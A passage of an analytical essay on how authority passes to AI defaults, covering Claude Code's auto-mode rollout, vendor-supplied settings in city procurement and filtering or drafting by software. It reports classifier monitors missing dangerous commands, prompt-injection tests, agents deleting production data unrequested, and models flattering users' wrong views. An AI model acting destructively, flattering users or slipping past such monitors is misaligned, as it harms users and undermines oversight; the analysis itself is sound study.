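| From (2026) | Who approves a risky command if nobody has changed the settings | What takes an extra step |
|---|---|---|
| Before 24 March | The user | Turning prompts off |
| 24 March | The user | Enabling auto mode, where the plan offers it |
| 10 July | The user | Selecting auto mode, now generally available |
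| 14 August | The classifier on Pro, Max and Team plans; the user elsewhere | Going back to prompts on those three plans |
| 28 September | The classifier on every plan, in the terminal and the VS Code editor | Going back to prompts on any plan |

Anthropic announced the August change a week ahead. People who had never set a default got a notice in the product, and their new sessions started in auto mode. Those who had chosen another mode might be asked once whether to switch, and kept their setting if they declined. Nothing changed where a Team administrator had set a default. Anyone could leave auto mode during a session with a keyboard shortcut.

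Enterprise customers, and those who pay through the API or a cloud provider, kept the old default a few weeks longer so that their administrators could review the change. Classmethod's *Trying auto mode with Claude Code via Amazon Bedrock*, written before their default changed, reported that sessions on Amazon's service prompted users for approval unless someone had configured another mode. Anthropic (2026) recorded the switch in the product's changelog, for cloud providers on 25 September and for every plan and provider on 28 September. The second entry was one of dozens, which covered matters such as tab layout. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an outside guide, confirmed the new default in its check of 12 November.

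Organisations using Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health information, are an exception and still start with approval prompts. So do unattended scripted runs, where the software refuses any action that would need approval. Some of those runs briefly started in auto mode from 29 September, until Anthropic reversed the change in a later version.

On 22 October, Anthropic added that auto mode would become the default the following week in most of its other Claude apps for Pro, Max and Team customers. It gave no date for Enterprise customers but promised to email their administrators before the change. At that point, Enterprise customers' programmers already had the new default in Claude Code, but their organisations' other Claude apps had not yet changed.

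Before these changes, Anthropic renamed its "default" mode, which asks for approval first, to "Manual". Settings files still use the value "default" for this mode, although it is no longer the default.

### What the vendor's figures can't show

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety pipeline had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of these flagged sessions, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database.

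The published rates are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they can differ even when two groups are equally harmful. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions each include ten with serious harm, and the pipeline catches all ten in each group. If it flags 160 manual sessions and 400 auto mode sessions in total, the rates would be 6.25 and 2.5 per cent. Nothing suggests that the pipeline behaved like this, but the published rates don't rule it out.

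Users had also picked their own mode, since auto mode was still optional that spring. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer interviews published by Anthropic, describes a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto who switches out of auto mode to work on production infrastructure and checks each action by hand. If many people do that, manual sessions will contain more of the dangerous work and would look worse even if people reviewed each action well.

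Two outside firms tested auto mode for Anthropic. Apollo Research, a British safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions and recommended fixes. The classifier's miss rate then fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Trajectory Labs tried prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, an average of only 0.09 per cent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off. The models themselves therefore resisted nearly all the attacks, and the result provides almost no evidence about how classifiers compare with human approval.

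Anthropic commissioned both tests and chose which results to publish. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he noted that it still let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation, especially of the claims about prompt injection.

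Productivity was also a motive. Anthropic says that auto mode users at its Team and Enterprise customers submit about 25 per cent more code changes for review. This figure again compares people who chose the mode with people who didn't, and productive programmers may have been quicker to adopt it. Vorwerck reports that the agent works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default.

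### Who handed over what

The transfer has four parts, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Some of this shift came from explicit choices. People turned off prompts, wrote broad rules or enabled auto mode while it was still optional, many of them before August. But one person can also make the choice for others. At the health company Garner, an administrator made auto mode the default for all 550 employees, and the interviews don't record whether any of them had a say.

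Habitual approval is harder to classify. The user kept formal authority over every command and answered each prompt, so formally she made hundreds of decisions. If she wasn't reading the prompts, the agent's proposals determined what happened, and she had already lost real authority. That loss can't be dated more precisely than somewhere between the first prompt and the fiftieth, and the point probably varied from day to day.

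Anthropic, the vendor, announced the change with named authors and a start date, and rolled it out over the following weeks. This was a default change rather than a non-decision in Bachrach and Baratz's sense, because Anthropic acted openly and explained its decision at length.

Users who did nothing afterwards either read the notice and decided not to act, or missed it and made no decision. Working out the proportions would require knowing both the share of sessions already in auto mode on 13 August and the share of people who later went back to prompts. Anthropic's announcement gives neither figure, and even the second would not separate users who were content from those who had not noticed.

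Anthropic's own argument weakens the notice as evidence of consent. If people click through permission prompts without reading them, they presumably click through a question about changing their default in much the same way, so a yes may come from someone who wasn't paying attention. The notice in the terminal doesn't even require an answer.

### Other ways to divide the work

The testers compared a prompt for every action with a classifier that decides by itself. They didn't test using the classifier to choose which actions a person should see. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, had built roughly that but dropped it when auto mode came out. As Vorwerck describes it, his program sent each pending action to a small model, which approved the routine 90 per cent and referred sensitive ones to a human.

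Anthropic uses a similar arrangement in a small part of its own product range. Since 14 October, when its agent browses the web in some cloud sessions outside auto mode, an action that the safety classifier flags on an approved site is referred to the user instead of being refused outright. The company has done the opposite in its tools for developers who build their own agents. Its set-up assistant now gives a new agent's built-in tools an automatic policy labelled "Judge risky actions" unless the developer asks for another. This default affects people who may never see a Claude settings page.

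Like Anthropic, OpenAI offered automated review. In July 2026, its competing agent, Codex, had a permission mode called Auto-review and another called Full Access. In the Trajectory Labs test, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.83 per cent of the time under Auto-review and 19.03 per cent under Full Access. But offering a mode is different from making it the default, and the test did not examine how many Codex users had chosen either one.

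It is unclear whether Zhou's arrangement would have kept people alert. Testers did better early in a session, which suggests that fewer prompts would help. But even then about five in six approved the dangerous command, so fewer prompts alone might not be enough. The prompts would probably also have to look different from the ones people had learned to dismiss.

### How much authority was left to lose

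On one reading, Anthropic removed a formality. People approved almost everything, they missed most of the dangerous commands in the one controlled test, and about half of them had already written rules to suppress the prompts. On this view, approving actions by reflex gives a user very little control over what happens, and she has more real authority if she watches the agent's work and steps in occasionally. Anthropic had argued in its February study that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and it advised regulators against requiring human approval of every action.

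The other reading begins with what happens when the user does nothing. The agent used to wait for her approval, but now it goes ahead unless the classifier blocks the action. A user who wants to approve actions herself therefore has to ask for a right she used to have automatically. The default also reversed for administrators, who used to have to enable auto mode for their organisations and now have to disable it if they don't want it.

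A user who gets a hundred prompts a day and refuses 3 per cent of them refuses three times a day. Anthropic hasn't said why users refused, but danger is unlikely to have been the only reason. People also refuse because a command will take too long, because they want to do that part themselves, or because the agent has misunderstood the job. The classifier checks for harm and for conflict with what the user has said. It can't detect an objection that the user would have formed only on seeing the command.

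The first reading looks mostly right for refusals of dangerous commands, though nearly all the evidence comes from the vendor. The second is more plausible for refusals of actions that are harmless but unwanted, and no published test has measured the loss.

Neither reading settles who made the choice, which is a separate question from whether the result is safer. Users who turned off every check delegated more deliberately than anyone else, and they had the least protection. Someone who missed the August notice may be much safer than before without having decided anything. Even if the classifier caught every dangerous command, Anthropic, not the user, would have chosen it to do the approving.

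Some users still choose which actions to approve themselves. Zhou runs auto mode for all his own coding, but returns to approving each step when the agent reviews a colleague's work on his behalf. An engineering manager at Garner set his agent not to send messages to other people without him. Both knew the setting existed and could tell in advance which work they would want to see. The old approval prompts required less foresight because they appeared whether or not the user had guessed that the next command would matter.

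## How AI functions enter organisations through vendors and purchasing rules

Organisations have something like an approval prompt for new software. An employee's request usually goes to the IT department, a lawyer or a purchasing office, and somebody has to agree before the organisation pays. A purchase is therefore a decision occasion, a datable moment at which an identifiable person could, or should, decide. But the review is triggered by spending or a new contract, so it doesn't happen if an AI system takes over part of somebody's job without either. The expenses company bought its software years before the vendor added automatic approval, so its purchasing office had nothing to sign in spring.

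The fullest account of how this works in practice is *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025). The researchers interviewed 19 employees of seven cities between December 2023 and June 2024, and read the purchasing handbooks, AI policies and contract templates they could get. They counted any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions as AI, so their examples include chatbots, gunshot detectors and school bus routing. Five of the seven cities couldn't build such systems themselves.

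For a large purchase, a city publishes a request for proposals, staff score the vendors' answers, and the city negotiates a contract with the winner. In some cities the council then votes on the contract. One purchasing specialist showed the researchers a past purchase in which ten colleagues each scored every bid from 1 to 15 on several criteria. People often failed to ask the important questions about AI during this process, but they had the chance to. An AI function can arrive in at least four ways without going through this process, or without anyone considering the part that matters.

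| Route | Who could have decided | What would have prompted them | Why it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| A free or cheap tool | The IT or purchasing office | A request to spend more than the limit | The price was below the limit |
| A contract copied from another government | The city's lawyers and technical staff | Negotiating the terms | Another government had already negotiated them |
| A function added to software already owned | The software's administrator, or whoever signed the contract | A new contract | The vendor added the function under the old one |
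| A threshold left as supplied | Whoever answers for the results, such as a police chief | An empty box to fill in during set-up | The box already had a number in it |

### Too cheap to review

Cities let staff make small purchases with a government purchasing card. Olivia (a pseudonym), a procurement director, explained that the spending limit exists to "triage risk", on the assumption that the most expensive projects are the riskiest. That assumption is reasonable for school buses but works badly for AI, where a free chatbot may handle confidential records. The software company Palantir gave New Orleans its predictive policing system for free, so a limit based on price would not have caught it.

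Adrian, an IT director in a large city, said his office could barely see what departments were buying when purchases were below some tens of thousands of dollars. He recalled an employee who used a free AI transcription tool without proper consent for the data it collected. The tool could have passed residents' information to the vendor, which might have used it to improve its models.

That employee made a choice, but she probably saw it as one about how to type up notes. The city made no choice, and neither did the people in the recordings. Colleagues can also lose track of which AI tools their organisation has bought. One interviewee believed that the city had "never purchased anything AI related", while others in the same city knew that it had.

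Nothing forces a city to work this way. In Mari's city, anything that involved a vendor went through central review, even a donation.

### Terms that another city negotiated

A city can also "piggyback" by adopting a contract that a vendor already has with another government. The second city decides to buy, but it often makes no decision about the terms because it accepts them without renegotiating.

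Contract terms are one of the main ways cities have tried to put controls on AI. The GovAI Coalition, a network of local governments, publishes model clauses that require a vendor to plan for AI incidents and let the city monitor and audit the system. A city that copies an older contract may get none of these protections. For tools below the spending limit, the city usually accepts the vendor's terms of use without negotiating.

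Johnson and colleagues conclude that AI most often reaches cities by these side routes rather than through formal competition. Their interviews are good evidence of the routes and how they work, but weaker evidence that they are the most common, because the researchers didn't count purchases. They found their first four cities through professional contacts, who introduced them to others. Ten of the 19 interviewees worked in cities of more than 500,000 people and only three in cities of fewer than 200,000. The study also leaves out vendors and residents. Smaller cities may have less review to bypass, or they may buy less AI, so it's hard to guess which way a broader sample would change the result.

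Johnson and colleagues also report that after the interviews, some cities joined peer networks, revised their purchasing practices and in some cases wrote new AI policies. Apparently, the interviews prompted changes that the purchasing system had not.

### Functions that arrive under an old contract

Vendors also add AI to products that a customer already pays for. Two of the interviewees described vendors that refused to let their cities opt out of new AI features. Six described trouble disabling AI features in software their cities depended on, such as office programs. These people had noticed the features and objected to them, so the inattention that keeps many individual users on a default doesn't explain why the features stayed. They might have had to give up the software to get rid of them. One city stopped paying for Zoom because staff were uncomfortable with its AI notetaker, but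 replacing the programs a city uses for its letters and budget would be a much bigger job.

On 8 December 2025, Microsoft announced that Copilot, the AI assistant in its office programs, would get access to Anthropic's models by default for most commercial customers. According to Microsoft, a new switch appeared in administrators' settings that day, already turned on, and the models became active on 7 January 2026. UC Today's *Microsoft 365 Copilot to Enable Anthropic Models by Default* reported that the models would activate automatically unless an administrator opted out first. Customers therefore had 30 days to opt out, including Christmas and New Year, and only an administrator could do so for the whole organisation. An administrator who missed the date could still turn the models off later.

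Microsoft's switch for Anthropic models was off by default in the EU, the UK and the countries of the European Free Trade Association. *Microsoft to Enable Anthropic Models by Default* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) noted that the change didn't apply to Microsoft's government clouds.

The change in contract terms probably mattered more than the switch. Previously, customers who wanted Anthropic's models had to opt in and accept Anthropic's commercial terms. Microsoft then made Anthropic a subprocessor, a company that handles customers' data on Microsoft's behalf, so Microsoft's existing data protection terms covered it. This was an improvement for customers who wanted the models, but it also meant a second AI company could start processing an organisation's documents without a second contract for anyone to review.

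A default of "off" can also be temporary. A later Microsoft notice, which appears in itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default*, concerned a separate setting for the office programs that was on by default, with some exceptions. If customers left it on, their Excel and PowerPoint requests to Anthropic's models would be processed outside the EU Data Boundary, the area within which Microsoft undertakes to keep European customers' data, from 4 May 2026. European administrators who had relied on the "off" default in January needed to check their settings again about four months later. In July 2026 Microsoft also added OpenAI as a subprocessor. Microsoft's *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* describes the setting for this as "initially" disabled.

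The second case concerns the Copilot app, a program for search, chat and AI agents. On 12 September 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it would install the app automatically on Windows computers that already had its desktop office programs. It planned to begin in October but moved the start to December, then suspended the installations in March 2026 and resumed them in June. Users were not asked, and the installation went ahead unless an administrator cleared a checkbox three menus down in an admin site. Customers in the European Economic Area were exempt. According to Microsoft's deployment guide, computers on the slower of its update schedules were also exempt, so some organisations avoided the app because of a choice about updates that they had probably made for unrelated reasons.

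Washington State University, a public institution, told its users in *Microsoft 365 Copilot App Install, October 2025* (2025) about a "permanent, Microsoft-driven change" that required no action, and explained where the university's own administrators could opt out.

Neither case is delegation in itself. Adding an icon to the Start menu doesn't hand over any decisions, and Collab365's *Microsoft will auto-install Copilot app on business PCs again from June* points out that the app doesn't activate paid functions for an organisation without licences. Replacing one company's model with another's doesn't change which jobs people and software do, although Park's comparison of models suggests that the recommendations may change. But the cases show that a supplier can bring a new AI function or a new AI company into an organisation within weeks, under an old contract, and treat silence as consent.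 A supplier could use the same process to introduce a function that approves invoices.

### A number that came with the software

Sometimes an organisation openly chooses an AI system but does not examine a consequential setting within it. Amazon's face-recognition service, Rekognition, scores how similar two faces are and reports a match when the score reaches a threshold. Amazon had set the default threshold at 80 per cent, which customers could change. Police in Orlando and in Washington State were using the service by 2018.

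That year, researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union used the software to compare members of Congress with a database of people who had been arrested, without changing the threshold. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) report in *Procurement as Policy* that it wrongly matched 28 members, about 5 per cent, and that a disproportionate number of the errors involved African-American and Latino members. Amazon's documentation recommended a threshold of at least 99 per cent for many police uses. It gave 80 per cent as an example for a much more harmless use, an app that finds similar-looking relatives in family photos.

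An engineer picks a default threshold of 80 to suit a general-purpose product, and it becomes a decision rule when a police department installs the product without changing it. When an officer submits a picture, the software discards every face that scores below 80, and she reviews the rest. She still decides whom to investigate, but the threshold has determined who could come under suspicion.

A threshold also contains a judgement about how bad mistakes are. Suppose that a reported match is correct with probability p, that a correct match is worth b to the police and the public, and that a wrong one does harm h. Reporting the match is worthwhile only if

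p × b > (1 − p) × h, or p > h / (h + b).

A cut-off of 0.80 is right if a wrong match does four times as much harm as a correct match does good, and 0.99 is right if it does 99 times as much. These figures are only illustrative, because a similarity score isn't the probability that two pictures show the same person. Testing can show how many errors each setting produces but not how many wrongful stops are acceptable for each suspect found. For this reason, Mulligan and Bamberger consider the threshold a question of public policy, not one for the software's designer.

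The police chief, or the officials she answers to, could have made that judgement. They would have had to make it if the software had required someone to enter a number before it would run. But the software came with a number already set, so it worked on the first day without anyone having to decide.

The dispute over police use of Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition system, has mostly ended. Amazon suspended police use in June 2020, at first for a year, and extended the suspension indefinitely in 2021. But the same problem can arise with any system that turns a score into a yes or no, including the model that flags unusual expense claims.

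### Buying a rule without debating it

Mulligan and Bamberger argue more broadly that American government agencies make policy through procurement. When a federal agency adopts a rule that affects the public, it normally has to publish a proposal, accept comments and give reasons that a court can review. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts contracts and internal management from the requirement to invite comments. An agency may therefore have to defend a rule that its own staff wrote, but not a comparable rule built into software it buys.

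The procedures in purchasing law are meant to protect things such as price, competition and fairness between bidders. As a rule, only a losing bidder can challenge the result, so a person whom the software misjudges has no standing to object to its purchase. This is a good example of what Schattschneider called the mobilization of bias.

Mulligan and Bamberger's main example is COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Wisconsin bought it from the company Northpointe, and judges there consulted its scores at sentencing. A defendant named Loomis challenged this, partly because of how the program might use gender. When he asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case in 2017, the federal government's lawyers agreed that gender raised "a serious constitutional question", but advised the court against taking the case because it was unclear how COMPAS accounted for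 gender. Mulligan and Bamberger found no evidence that Wisconsin had ever deliberated about how the program should treat gender, and conclude that the state left the matter to the vendor. The state also hadn't tested whether the program worked for defendants in Wisconsin, although a report had recommended doing so.

Wisconsin's lack of knowledge was common. Mulligan and Bamberger cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who requested records on six algorithmic programs from 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction could supply both the algorithm and details of how its developers had built it.

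A rule buried in a model can matter a great deal, as a 2002 case shows. To detect fraud in the food stamp program, the Department of Agriculture used a system that flagged unusual purchases, such as several large ones within minutes or many for round sums. On that basis, the department barred several groceries that served mainly Muslim East African customers. A reporter found ordinary explanations for the purchases. Women often shopped together in twos and threes, families without cars bought in bulk, and people ordered halal meat by the dollar and sometimes bought an entire goat. The model's design had settled the policy question of whether one definition of suspicious shopping should apply to everybody.

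As a remedy, Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to treat such systems as they would a new policy, with technical experts, public participation and software that exposes the value judgements built into it. The Regulatory Review's *Procuring the Algorithmic State With Better Policy Analysis* notes that they don't ask for this with every purchase. Someone must therefore decide which purchases make policy before anybody has looked at them closely. There is some precedent for opening such decisions to comment, which the Department of Agriculture did voluntarily for 42 years until it revoked the practice in 2013.

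### Reviews that start with AI instead of money

Three of the seven cities in Johnson and colleagues' study had created an AI review outside the formal purchasing process. An employee who wants an AI tool fills in a form or opens a ticket, and IT staff assess the risks. For systems they consider high-risk, some cities add usage rules, public reporting or regular checks after the system goes live. Because the review doesn't depend on a tool's price, it can also cover free tools.

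Reviewers still have to find out that the tool exists. Hana's city built its review into a central purchasing system that staff had used for years, and she was fairly confident of catching any AI that came through it. Most of the cities had less centralised purchasing. In every city, the process began when an employee wanted to acquire something, which does not happen when a function arrives in an update.

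The reviewers' powers differed too. In Rebecca's city, AI purchases needed the review's approval. When a vendor told her that basic facts about its model's performance were "proprietary", she refused the purchase. Reviewers elsewhere could only advise, and many purchases went ahead although the vendor had failed to meet the city's standards. Those purchases were choices by the city, because somebody objected and lost. Even Dahl's method of counting wins and defeats would have recorded them.

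### Relying on the vendor by choice

Delegating choices to a supplier can be a good decision. Mulligan and Bamberger acknowledge that agencies often buy finished products because they are realistic about their own abilities. A small city with no data scientists may choose to leave every setting of a system unchanged because it trusts the vendor's judgement over its own, and it may be right to do so.

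This kind of trust has limits. Amazon presumably knew better than any sheriff how Rekognition's error rate changes with the threshold, but it had no special insight into how many innocent people a town should be willing to investigate. A department that kept the 80 per cent default also wasn't following Amazon's advice, which was to use 99 per cent. To follow it, someone would have had to read the manual and change the setting.

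Some administrators notice a vendor's default and turn it off. In October 2025, one wrote on Microsoft's community site that he had already disabled automatic installation of the Copilot app throughout his organisation's production environment until his team understood how the installation worked. He asked how the app would get onto computers where the team had blocked the Windows Store. He had seen the announcement, had access to the setting and worked somewhere that kept tight control over its software. Not every organisation has someone in that position, and Microsoft warned in guidance in the same discussion that a separate team might manage the admin site.

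## Who chooses the cases and options that reach a person

A person who must sign every decision may still control very little, even if her organisation bought its AI system openly and checked its settings. She can rule only on what reaches her. If software has already dropped most of the cases, written the answer or narrowed the choices, she keeps formal authority over a decision that was largely settled before she saw it. A 1978 economic model, built to explain votes on public spending, helps to work out how much control she has left.

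### An offer she can only accept or refuse

In many American school districts, officials propose a budget and residents vote yes or no. The usual theory of majority voting predicted that the median voter's preferred budget would win, because a proposal further from it would lose to a closer one. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, pointed out that these votes have no rival proposal. Voters can only choose between the offer and the fall-back that takes effect if they refuse. The law usually sets this fall-back in advance, perhaps at last year's budget or at zero. In the model, the proposer knows what voters will accept and wants to spend as much as possible, possibly because they sincerely believe in education.

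A single reviewer can stand in for the voters. Suppose that outcomes run from 0 to 10, that she wants 5, and that she dislikes missing it equally in either direction. The proposer wants 9. If refusing leaves the outcome at 2, which is 3 points from her ideal, she accepts anything from 2 to 8. The proposer offers 8 and she approves it, since Romer and Rosenthal assume that people vote yes when they are indifferent. If refusing leaves the outcome at 4, she accepts only 4 to 6, so the most the proposer can get is 6.

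| Refusal leaves | She accepts | Outcome | Distance from what she wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 10 | 9 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 to 8 | 8 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 to 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 5 | only 5 | 5 | 0 |

If refusing would leave the outcome at 2, she ends up with 8, which is as far from 5 as 2 is. Her veto has only protected her from a 9.

The worse the fall-back, the more the proposer gains from controlling the offer. Romer and Rosenthal therefore reach the odd conclusion that most voters may be better off if officials can raise some money without asking them. In the example, a rule that gave the proposer 4 automatically would lower the final outcome from 8 to 6.

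In an office, the fallback is often the old way of doing the work. While the expenses company still employs people who can check claims by hand, the clerk can reject a batch of the model's verdicts and cause only a day's delay. Once those people have left, rejecting a batch means a backlog and angry colleagues, so she will sign worse batches than before, even though nobody has changed the software or her right to refuse.

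Romer and Rosenthal's voters can't amend the offer, but office workers usually can. A simple extension, which isn't in their paper, lets the reviewer write her own version at a cost of k points. She now accepts any offer x for which

|x − 5| ≤ min(k, |r − 5|)

where r is the outcome if she refuses. With r = 2 and k = 1, the proposer can get only 6 instead of 8. At k = 0.5 it gets 5.5. But if redrafting costs her 3 points or more, the outcome is 8 again, and her right to redraft makes no difference. Anything that makes a draft harder to replace raises k, such as its length, missing sources or two hundred other drafts in the queue.

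She accepts the offer in all these cases, so her approval rate is 100% at both 5.5 and 8. A firm that looked only at that rate would not see the difference.

### Software without an aim

The model fits AI systems best when someone with an interest in the outcome controls the output. A supplies vendor, for example, could tune its purchasing assistant to suggest the largest order a busy manager will accept. Its usage records would show roughly where managers start refusing, which is the knowledge the proposer has in the model.

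Often, though, nobody is trying to get a particular outcome. A language model that drafts replies to complaints needn't have a preferred level of compensation, and its vendor probably doesn't have one either. There is then no proposer who wants 9, but the reviewer will still sign anything from 2 to 8 if refusal leaves 2 and redrafting takes a lot of work. Whether the draft she signs offers 3 or 7 depends on patterns from the model's training, on somebody's old template, or on chance. She has lost control of where in that range the outcome falls, but nobody else has deliberately gained it.

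The 1978 model also assumes that voters know what they are voting on, whereas a reviewer often can't tell a 5 from an 8 without redoing the work. If she mistakes an 8 for a 5, she accepts it even when refusal would leave 4, so she can lose more than the model predicts. The model covers only a single vote, but a sequel, *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979), considers uncertain turnout and proposers who exploit a series of elections. Software makes such a series easy to run, because an agent can produce another draft seconds after a refusal, while the reviewer has to find time to read each one.

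### Cases that never arrive

A recruiter can't act on an application she never sees. Suppose that 200 people apply for a job, software passes 20 of them, and the recruiter interviews five and hires one. She chooses freely, but if she would have preferred someone among the other 180, she won't learn that from her work. If the software only sorts the applications, she can still scroll down to number 140, though this is tedious. If it removes the 180, she has to find out that they exist before she can look through them.

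The American lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday* concerns this kind of screening. Workday runs a platform that people use to apply for jobs at many companies. Derek Mobley alleges that its AI-based recommendation system discriminated against applicants by race, age and disability. Four more plaintiffs, all over 40, joined him. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (16 May 2025), they allege that they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and that employers rejected them almost every time without an interview. JCA's *Hiring Discrimination Lawsuit Claiming Ageism* reports that Mobley cited overnight rejections as evidence of automated screening. That is weak evidence by itself, since a person could have entered the rejections during the day and the system could have sent them later.

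The May 2025 order provisionally let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which others in a similar position can join. Mobley had asked to include everyone aged 40 or over who had applied through the platform since 24 September 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations". *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*, published by Mealey's, reports that Judge Rita Lin held that he had adequately alleged a unified policy of using AI to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants".

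The central issue was whether Workday's system has a disparate impact on applicants over 40, meaning that it disadvantages them disproportionately, whether or not anybody intended that. Employers still decide whom to hire, but according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, Lin held that common evidence could address this issue however much weight particular employers gave the system's recommendations. A court can therefore examine the system without first finding a person who decided to exclude older applicants.

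None of this establishes that the software discriminated. The bar for preliminary certification is low, and employers typically ask the court to undo the certification once both sides have exchanged evidence, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Eligible applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join (press release from the law firm Wiggins Childs Pantazis Fisher & Goldfarb, 2026). On 22 June 2026, Lin partly refused Workday's request to dismiss further claims. She let claims under California law continue because Workday allegedly designs and operates its screening tools from California (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). In the latest ruling listed on Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* page, dated 6 July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately against a decision that job applicants can bring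 disparate impact claims under federal age discrimination law. The court had not yet decided whether the allegations were true.

Screening can also single people out for scrutiny. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, describes how the Dutch tax authority looked for fraud in childcare benefit claims using a risk model that treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. The authority subjected the people it flagged to rigid enforcement and debt collection. Its officers could in theory review any file, but the flag created a presumption of guilt that was practically impossible to overcome. Unlike a recruiter with a filtered list, these officers did see the affected cases, but the cases were already labelled as suspicious.

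Software that searches documents for a person screens evidence in a similar way. It typically scores each document by how closely it resembles the question and passes on the top few. Niu compares this with the Tang dynasty in China, where court eunuchs who carried messages to the emperor gradually came to control which ones he read first. They could influence his decisions without forging anything, for example by showing him a report of famine only after he had approved a military campaign.

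An organisation can check a filter with fairly little work by having someone read a random sample of what it removed. If the recruiter reads 30 of the 180 rejected applications and finds two people she would have interviewed, the filter probably removed about a dozen such people, though the margin of error is wide. For document searches, Niu proposes logging the documents that the system retrieved but left out because they ranked too low or were too long. Reviewers could then look, without access to the vendor's model, for patterns such as a legal tool repeatedly dropping one side's precedents.

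### Drafts that become the decision

Niu's main historical example of drafting is the Ming dynasty. In 1380 the Hongwu Emperor abolished the post of prime minister to take all executive power himself. One man could not read everything that arrived from the provinces, so secretaries began attaching a slip of paper with a proposed reply to each document. The emperor could approve the reply in red ink or write a different one. The dynasty's official history describes the result: "whatever the Cabinet proposes, the Emperor approves". Niu argues that the draft worked as a default because the emperor could approve it with a stroke of his brush but had to work through the whole matter himself to reject it.

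In the model's terms, k was very high. But a secretary who wanted to keep his post would also have tried to guess what the emperor would have written, so some of the emperor's approval probably reflected agreement.

Niu's modern example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a lawyer filed a brief citing precedents that ChatGPT had invented. Many people blamed the lawyer, but Niu blames the arrangement, because the brief was fluent and properly formatted, and checking every citation took far more effort than accepting it. Both explanations seem partly right. Looking up a few cases is little work compared with the risk of misleading a court, so the effort of checking, k, doesn't fully explain why he filed the brief. He presumably thought the draft was sound. Its fluency made it hard for him to see how far it was from what he wanted, and the 1978 model leaves out this uncertainty. Specialised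 tools reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Niu cites tests published in 2024 in which leading legal research products gave false answers roughly 17 to 33 per cent of the time.

Fear of blame can also make a draft hard to reject. A reviewer who overrules the software and turns out to be wrong has to explain why she ignored it, but if she follows it and it is wrong, she can blame the system. Disagreeing is therefore riskier for her, even when she could write an alternative in two minutes.

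Unlike the budget proposer's, some drafts follow the reader's stated view too closely. Developers tune language models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and Niu cites research in which models agreed with users' stated views even when those views were wrong. A manager who mentions that she favours a plan may therefore get a memo that supports it. She wanted 5 on the 0 to 10 scale and got 5, which looks like perfect obedience, but she might have wanted 3 if the memo had included the evidence against her plan.

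Niu also ran a statistical test on ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024 and found that governments with more digitised services were somewhat less likely to have a publicly recorded AI failure in a given year. Niu grants that such governments may simply be safer. The data do not measure drafting, so the argument that drafts become decisions depends on the history and on older psychological research into how people rely on automation.

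### Judges who get a recommendation

A recommendation might change a decision simply because it contains useful information. A judge who learns that a defendant is unlikely to reoffend has a good reason to release him, and this needn't involve any loss of control. To find out whether the recommendation also works as a default, researchers have to separate its effect from the effect of the prediction behind it.

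A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk assessment when setting bail. It made release without money bail the presumed outcome for defendants rated low or moderate risk, though judges could still decide otherwise. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, the economist Alex Albright compared cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they didn't. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation made a lenient decision substantially more likely, apart from any effect of the predicted risk. Albright's explanation is that judges could defend themselves by citing the recommendation if a released defendant went on to commit a violent crime.

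That fits the account of blame above, but judges still had considerable power. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) examined more than a million Kentucky criminal cases. The law considerably changed how judges set bail, but it increased releases only a little, and the changes in bail faded as judges returned to their old habits. The two findings are compatible because a recommendation can change the outcome of close cases while judges continue to overrule it in many others.

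People can also override a tool selectively. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied an American child welfare hotline whose risk tool had sometimes displayed wrong scores because of a technical fault. The staff who screened calls were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. They had other information, including the allegations in the call, and this probably matters more than any general willingness to disagree with a computer. The recruiter who sees only 20 of 200 applications has no comparable information about the other 180.

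### Options an adviser won't recommend

A manager who can ignore an AI system's advice has more freedom than a voter facing a single budget, but the advice may hardly vary with what she tells the system. Park, whose comparison of models before and after alignment training was discussed earlier, tested this with 20 business dilemmas. In one, contamination in a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can keep producing and monitor it or halt production to find the source. Alignment training should favour halting. Park gave the models a neutral version of each dilemma and three versions that added pressure from shareholders, a financial crisis or competitors. He collected 50 answers to each version, or 4,000 per model.

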